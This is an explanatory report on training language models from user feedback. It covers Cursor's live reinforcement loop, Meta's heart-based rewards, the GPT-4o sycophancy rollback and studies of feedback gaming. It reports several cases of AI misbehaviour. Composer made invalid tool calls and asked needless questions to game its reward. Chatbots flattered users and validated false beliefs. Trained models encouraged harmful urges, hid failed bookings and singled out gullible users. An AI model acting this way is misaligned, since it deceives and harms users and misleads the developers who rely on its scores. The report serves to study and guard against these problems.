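KTO can also handle lopsided feedback. If a product collects ten times as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, the developers can give each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight. In one experiment, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples, and the resulting model still beat one trained with a standard method on the full set of paired comparisons. But they made most of their "good" and "bad" labels by splitting up existing comparisons, so these results don't show how well KTO works on ratings from a real product's users. The formula also can't filter out a bad preference that most raters share, such as the preference for agreeable answers behind OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025.

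### Cursor's five-hour loop

Most companies release a new model every few months. Cursor built a much faster loop for updating Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which edits whole files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the loop as it stood on March 26, 2026, when Cursor published their *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The product has since changed owners and is now called Grok Build, though it keeps the software that runs its coding agent (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

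In each cycle, Cursor recorded how programmers responded to the current checkpoint. It converted billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals and calculated how to adjust all the model's weights. It then tested the updated model on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. If the model had not become significantly worse, Cursor released it. Each cycle took about five hours, so a programmer could use two versions in one day.

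Cursor trained Composer on live feedback in addition to its main training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main training, in which the model practised on a large set of coding tasks in simulated sessions. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it can't do the same for a real programmer, who gives vague instructions, changes their mind and deletes code they don't like.

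Speed matters because the training method works properly only with data from the current version of the model. The method, called a policy gradient, starts from responses the model produced with some randomness. For each response, it computes the change in weights that would make that response more likely, then multiplies the change by the reward. The average of these changes points towards a higher reward only if the responses came from the current version, so the method needs new responses after each update.

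Suppose the users who complained about long answers were getting 600 words, and an update cuts the typical answer to 200. If the company keeps training on the old complaints, it will push the model towards even shorter answers, although nobody has objected to 200 words. Jackson and his co-authors warn about this kind of overshoot. Even fresh feedback is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch of interactions. Cursor's earlier loop for code completion was faster still, at one and a half to two hours per step.

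Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions of a product. Edits by the new version were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for responses. The gains in user satisfaction are modest, and Cursor published them without sample sizes or margins of error. The method also trains on signals like kept edits and unhappy replies, so improvements in them are weak evidence that the code itself got better.

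The loop also produced two clear cases of reward hacking, which means raising the reward score without doing what it was meant to measure. Composer often calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad outcomes.

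In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often the right response to a vague request, but a quirk in the reward meant that it never became the worse option. Without a correction, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

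### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in the software that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that the cheating is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas programmers who need working code will notice that something is wrong, and their reactions will alert the company to the flaw.

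Training on real sessions avoids two problems with simulated tasks. The first is that a simulated task can contain traces of its own answer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which engineers deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the outline of a deleted function. A programmer who wants a new feature has no deleted copy for the model to find. The second problem is that models can behave differently in a simulation if they recognise it as one, as the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

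However, Cursor's examples don't support its argument well. Composer's hacks exploited the scoring software, so it hardly mattered whether they fooled the users. A broken tool call may well have annoyed a programmer, but Cursor was throwing that evidence away. Staff monitoring revealed the needless questions, just as monitoring tools revealed the tricks in the simulated tasks. Jackson and his co-authors also reason, correctly, that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking occurs when it doesn't.

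Meta's work on hearts provides a stronger test, because the signal came straight from users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a response would receive a heart. They included extra examples of hearts to raise their share of the data from about 0.1% to 10%. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, using the same scores for helpfulness and safety but giving different weights to predicted hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the three and recorded responses to at least a million prompts per version.

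| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The smaller increase is less certain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many of them.

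People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. Training two versions of the model on hearts, each with a different weight on them, caused both to say goodbye at the wrong time. In one example, the version with the smaller weight answered a greeting with a farewell. The version with the larger weight said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

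Yet users gave the most hearts to the version with the most obvious hack. Training had also made the model's tone warmer, which may explain most of the increase, so the hearts don't prove that users liked the goodbyes. Meta could also learn little from hearts about people who were irritated and left. But if users had reliably given fewer hearts to responses with the hack, Meta could have seen the heart rate fall. Instead it rose, and the researchers found the problem by reading the responses.

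The same study shows how a developer can predict one effect of training and miss another. Before training on hearts, Han and his co-authors used their reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. Each version's average score closely tracked how many hearts it had received from users, with a correlation of 0.95. So Meta could forecast well whether a new model would receive more hearts, but not what the model would do to get them. The researchers note that this is especially hard to work out when users rather than researchers define what the reward stands for.

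Rewarding hearts also conflicted with safety. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate ones. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety score to compensate. To reduce the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score.

Cursor's argument is most convincing when users can check the result and have a reason to do so. If code fails to run, for example, the user will usually be annoyed within minutes. The argument is less convincing when a fault is pleasant or takes longer to appear. Shoppers in Liang's study rated the worse chatbot slightly higher until they learned what they had bought.

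### Learning from what users write

A written reply often shows what was wrong with an answer, which a heart or thumb rating can't do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again with some feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback.

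The researchers turned these replies into training data with a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. Suppose a user asks for more statistics in an answer. The model rewrites the answer to include them, and the two versions are paired, with the rewrite marked as better. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to answer the original question with something like the rewrite, so a later user may not have to ask for statistics.

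Retraining a shared model on user feedback could give everyone one person's tastes, like the vegan pasta recipes that Don-Yehiya and her co-authors warned about. RLHI tries to avoid this by adding a summary of the user's preferences to the context during training. The model learns, for example, to include statistics when a user's summary mentions them, so the shared model gets better at adapting to different people. For questions without follow-up, the researchers generated 64 answers and used a reward model to select the best and worst for that user.

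Both versions of the method were better at personalisation and following instructions than the alternatives the researchers tested. Rewrites based on feedback also raised a small Llama model's average on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. The conditions were somewhat artificial, though. The "users" in the reasoning experiment were simulated, and they always pointed to a real mistake. For the other experiments, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so the users' remarks referred to answers that were no longer in the data. Jin and her co-authors also found they had to filter the data carefully to get good results.

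*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* helps explain why filtering feedback matters. In a test on fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Some users also praised a model for going along with a harmful request, so a company that rewarded every praised answer would teach its model to break its safety rules.

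Even genuine complaints were of limited use. The researchers had a stronger model replace answers that users had disliked, sometimes using the user's comment and sometimes using only the original question. A reward model given the comment preferred the comment-based answer only 48% of the time, which is about chance. Without the comment, that fell to 19%. An answer tailored to one person's complaint can look worse to a judge that hasn't seen the complaint.

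Training on such answers helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written for testing, but not on the longer and more complex questions in WildBench. Jin and her co-authors found that user comments improved their rewrites, but they discarded any rewrite that their reward model scored below the original, and they took each user's preferences into account in training. Comments are most useful when they are correct and apply to more than one person, but software still has trouble identifying them.

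Some newer methods add a user's comment to the context of a copy of the model, called the teacher. The original model writes a response without the comment, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in that response. Training then moves the original model's probabilities closer to the teacher's. This indicates which parts of the response to change, which a single score for the whole conversation can't do.

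*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The hint included the shopper's next message, which might point out that the suggested product ignored a stated requirement. The researchers had first trained the agent to give a higher rank to the product the shopper eventually bought. Adding the shoppers' messages helped the agent learn why a recommendation had failed, and the combined method improved both recommendations and responses in tests on real shopping logs. Cursor used similar hints in Composer 2.5's simulated training. When the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, the engineers inserted a list of the available tools at that point, so one mistake among hundreds of tool calls still produced a clear training signal.

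A model can also write its own hints. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model reviews logs of its past attempts and writes down general lessons. Training then teaches it to act as if those lessons were in its context. The researchers tested this on two text-based puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without telling the models the rules. The models solved more puzzles after each round, and by the third round of Frozen Lake, one of them needed only about 70% as much text per turn.

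Unlike users, the games gave accurate feedback on every move, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on ordinary conversations. If it did, it would move lessons, including any false ones, from text that people can read and delete into model weights, where people can't read or delete them.

### What companies disclose about training on user data

Meta, like OpenAI and Google, has used people's chats to train its models. Han and colleagues took both their training examples and their test results from people using Meta's public chatbot.

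Cursor has been unusually open about using its customers' sessions. It helped SpaceXAI train Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens from real interactions between developers and coding agents. The aim was to teach the model how agents work inside a codebase and to expose it to existing software. This is a much broader use of customer data than collecting ratings, because the model learns from the interactions themselves.

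Such sessions can contain a customer's private code, so it matters who receives the data. In the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched its Grok Bot agent in August 2026, Cursor engineers found a potential problem with data from the project. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes the inquiry that followed.

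## Do user ratings reward good answers or agreeable ones?

People may approve of an answer because it takes their side, not only because it is good, so a company that treats ratings as a measure of quality may train its model to be agreeable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable, and said that training on user ratings may have contributed. Later studies found that people often rate agreeable answers more highly, but the studies differ widely on how strong the preference is.

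### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reconstructed the history of the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different training recipes, kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these with some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

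HH combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Results from offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. The A/B test measured votes, side-by-side choices and usage. Since OpenAI had just added votes to the training reward, a model that had learned to win votes through flattery would probably do well in that test.

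OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, an informal step it calls a "vibe check". Some felt that HH was slightly off, but accounts differ on how clearly they identified sycophancy as the fault. According to OpenAI, the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

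OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It later acknowledged more serious effects, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

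The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI added the new reward signal, saw good test results and released the update despite some testers' doubts. Its explanation of why the model became more sycophantic is tentative. On May 2, 2025, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not say what this signal measured or how much influence it had lost.

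An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose training compares a frank answer and a flattering one to the question about the cereal cafe. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, while a signal based on users' votes scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. Cutting this share to 70% still leaves the frank answer ahead, by 0.68 to 0.62. Another cut of the same size would also look harmless if engineers tested it alone, but the two cuts together reduce the share to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

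Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon after the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The votes probably contributed, but it is unclear how much. To measure their effect, OpenAI would need to retrain the model without them and compare the results, and neither of its statements describes such an experiment.

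OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over a model's personality or other behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI planned to change the feedback itself by giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

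These reforms did not remove the commercial pressure to please users. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT‑4o, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

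### Thumbs-up for risky conversations

One bad update can't show whether ratings generally favour flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for broader evidence in more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They searched for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In some of the most severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that conspirators were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people apparently sent word for word.

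Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076%. But among the rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average. This was true of all three kinds of risk and consistent across topics.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave an above-average share of thumbs-up votes, and most showed no sign of doubting the belief. The share was well below average among users who had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that was not theirs. Some, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude "it wasn't me".

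That difference comes partly from how the researchers identified actions against a user's values. They often looked for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. Someone who followed bad advice without regretting it, or who never returned to complain, would probably not be counted. The low ratings therefore don't show that users generally rate bad advice poorly after acting on it.

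The higher ratings are also limited evidence. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked other parts of it, and the researchers could not observe how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users had found these risks obvious and unpleasant, they would probably have given the conversations fewer thumbs-up votes than average.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude draft 3,600 test conversations and selected the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. They then had Claude write 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share of selected answers that were disempowering. The reward model did not favour disempowering answers the way raw votes seem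 to, but it did not make them less common either.

### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Experiments can test the effect of agreement more directly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

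Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. The same people became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

Many people described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who rates such a chatbot highly may sincerely believe that it assessed them honestly. If so, removing careless and insincere ratings from a company's data would not remove theirs.

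These experiments always used a chatbot that disapproved of the user as the alternative. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore be due to users disliking criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 people talk briefly with this chatbot, a sycophantic one and a challenging one, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot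 more often said it gave the most objective advice.

In another of their experiments, people rated the sycophantic chatbot much higher than the neutral one for emotional support and reassurance, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A thumbs-up combines all of these judgements. If users give more thumbs-ups after an update, the company can't tell whether the advice improved or people just felt more understood.

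More experience with the chatbot did not correct the ratings. Over three weeks of regular conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful than people with the neutral one found theirs, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social life outside the study (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). The shoppers in Liang's study, by contrast, lowered their ratings once they learned what they had bought. Bad advice about a friendship rarely has such a clear result, so collecting ratings later may help less with personal questions than with shopping.

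### Meta's check of the preference data

If people generally prefer agreement, the datasets developers use to train reward models should show it. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so the researchers had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgements about inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples.

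In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining 39.6%.

| Dataset | Who chose the answers | Gap for all comparisons | Gap when a factual claim was valid | Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
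| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena. So some of the apparent preference for flattery is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

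However, the averages hide a strong preference among Chatbot Arena users who made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. They favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they like, whereas the annotators for Community Alignment were taking part in a study of diverse values and may have thought more about what a good answer should do.

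Users generally preferred agreeable answers more strongly when they seemed defensive or wanted validation. But Chatbot Arena users who were wrong and open to criticism preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

These results weaken the claim that human feedback teaches flattery because people always prefer it. However, none of the datasets consists of thumbs-up votes from a product like ChatGPT, and the researchers did not train a model on any of them to see what it would learn. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are correct, its ratings could favor agreement for good reason, but a model trained on it could learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

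### How training can enlarge a small preference

Even a slight preference among raters can turn into a strong tendency in a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach that Ouyang and his co-authors used.) A reward model gives a slightly higher score to the kind of answer that people choose more often, and reinforcement learning then favours that kind, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

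original probability × e^(k × reward).

The number k is the strength of the training. A higher k means a smaller penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and every answer that accepts it has the same reward, as does every answer that corrects it. The odds that the model accepts the belief then become

new odds = old odds × e^(k × reward gap).

If the original model accepts the false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and raters prefer acceptance to correction 55% of the time, a standard reward model would score acceptance higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The trained model would then accept the false belief 23% of the time with k = 1 and 65% of the time with k = 10. If raters preferred acceptance only 51% of the time, the figure at k = 10 would be 27%.

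These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a gap of a few points in a dataset doesn't limit how sycophantic the model can become. If raters prefer corrections, the same process makes the model less sycophantic. The result also depends on the starting point, since a model that originally accepted the belief 0.1% of the time would still accept it less than 1% of the time at k = 10, even with the 55% preference. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs, and that the reward gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

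Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a gradual increase of this kind in real training runs, but with AI judges instead of human raters. Developers often have a language model score answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The researchers deliberately chose 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude write rubrics for them. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

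They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with rubrics that emphasised one of the values and others with rubrics that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the others. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.88% compared with 36.93%). The rate with a neutral rubric was 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. Among rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

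The experiment shows that replacing users' votes with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the pressure to agree. But it doesn't measure how much sycophancy such rubrics cause in commercial assistants, because the researchers chose the values to produce an effect and trained only one small model.

### User profiles add to the problem

A model can also become more agreeable without further training. In the third part of their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages from imaginary users. No message made a claim that was simply correct. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

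For GPT‑4o, the profile raised the rate from about 28% to 46%. That fits OpenAI's observation that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta study was not designed to explain the April update.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. A profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by only 2 to 3 points in Meta's test, compared with 45 points in the study by Jain and colleagues. Their ten questions all concerned personal conflicts, and their profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Gemini's rate also had less room to rise in Meta's test, where it agreed inappropriately almost half the time even without a profile.

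Comparing 6.97 points with 2.95 also doesn't show whether profiles or rubrics have the larger effect, because Meta tested the profiles on 14 finished assistants and the rubrics on one small model that it trained itself. A company that wants to know which matters more in its own product would have to vary both in the same model.

Users can improve their chances of getting a frank answer by asking for one. Without a profile, the models inappropriately agreed with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those that invited criticism.

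### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge replies that clearly took opposite sides on whether those people had behaved well. Meta's datasets cover every kind of request, and in 40% to 70% of the comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, so those choices could not reveal a preference for agreement. The closest match to Cheng's experiments in Meta's data is the set of invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where users also chose whichever answer they liked, and they showed a strong preference for agreement.

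Votes inside a product probably resemble those cases more than they resemble the average comparison in a dataset. People rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and nobody asks them to consider what would make a good answer for others. The small share of users who vote may also differ from the rest. Anthropic's votes are consistent with this account, since risky conversations were rated better than average, though they were a small part of the total.

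Users' preference for agreeable answers can harm a model trained on their votes, but the extent of the harm depends on how much the votes count, how long training continues and whether other reward signals favour correcting the user. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the votes alone. If OpenAI's early assessment was right, its primary reward signal had limited the pressure to agree until several changes together weakened that signal. That would explain why companies can train on votes for years with tolerable results and then release a model that is plainly worse.

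Companies can change what they ask users as well as how they use the replies. In an experiment reported in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people compared answers from a model and a retrained version of it. When asked only for their immediate preference, people favoured the original's answers. When asked for a preference that took self-discovery into account, people chose the retrained version more often, though not by enough to show a clear majority for it. A company that asked only for immediate preferences would have kept the original.

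## Can a model learn to manipulate the people who rate it?

OpenAI's flattering update behaved in much the same way with everyone, and users noticed within days. A model that misled only the people who would reward it for doing so would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models that learned to do this when they were trained on ratings from simulated users. The paper's term for this behaviour is feedback gaming, which means that the model raises its score by influencing or deceiving the person who gives the feedback.

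### Why influence can pay

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) described this possibility before today's chatbots were released. It uses the example of a program that recommends news, whose developers judge it by how well it predicts what readers will click. The program can raise its score by learning to predict better, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. The paper calls the second method auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The developers wanted better predictions, but the score they chose also rewards changing the audience.

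Such an incentive can exist without affecting what a program learns. If training uses only the immediate result of each recommendation, it doesn't reward the program for making its audience more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service and added a second layer of training, which ran 20 copies of the recommender and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, without changing how they were scored. Predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, because a copy that had made its readers predictable was more likely to be kept. The simulation assumed that recommendations change readers, so it is not evidence that they do. It does show that a technical change in how developers select models can make an existing incentive start to affect what the models learn. OpenAI's practice of trying several versions of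 GPT‑4o on users and keeping the one they liked is also a form of selection.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when the rater's standards change. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will convert him. Bob ends up satisfied, and his latest ratings don't show that anything went wrong.

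Developers can't reliably prevent manipulation by changing how far ahead the system plans. A system that plans only one step ahead can't plan slow persuasion, but it may choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. A system that plans further ahead accounts for that loss, but it can also benefit from persuading people slowly. In standard RLHF, people rate an answer after reading it, so a persuasive answer can influence its own rating in a single step.

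Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should maximise when people's preferences can change. Each either rewarded some unwelcome influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious definitions allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to having no system. Under that definition, the system could not do anything in Bob's case.

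### Two users with different ratings

Training can also exploit differences between users. Suppose Maya and Tom are trying to quit smoking, and both ask an assistant whether one cigarette would matter. Maya wants honest advice. Tom wants permission. This invented example shows how they would rate the answers out of 10:

| What the model does | Maya's rating | Tom's rating | Average if half of users are like Tom | Average if 2% of users are like Tom |
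|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone to smoke | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2.14 |
| Advises Maya honestly and encourages Tom | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.02 |

Treating them differently scores highest in both populations. If people like Tom are rare, the average score barely rises, but the model still gains five points every time it encourages one of them.

This works only if the model can tell users apart. Let p be the chance that a user is like Tom. Encouragement scores 9p + 2(1 − p) on average, and honesty scores 4p + 8(1 − p). Encouragement scores higher only when p is above 6/11, or about 55%. If only 2% of users are like Tom and the model has no information about individual users, it would do best to be honest with everyone.

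### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn such a policy in training without anyone pointing it out. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | Encourage the urge |
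| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10 in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini did so in the advice setting. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

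The original model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO only makes the model more likely to repeat highly rated answers it has already written. Slightly more indulgent answers apparently scored slightly better, and each round built on the one before. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering taking medicine from work and selling it to fund his gambling. The trained model called the plan "clever" and gave advice on avoiding detection.

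In the booking setting, the simulated customers could not see the tool's error message, and they gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it questioned the trip itself, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This did not depend on the users being gullible, and anyone who can't check an assistant's work could reward the same behaviour.

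### Targeting 2% of users

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups because it was unrealistic to assume that everyone would reward harmful encouragement. "Gameable" users rated such encouragement highly, and the notes the model read about them implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users rated sound advice highly, and their notes described them as independent.

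Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harm to gameable users did not appear to decrease much as their share fell.

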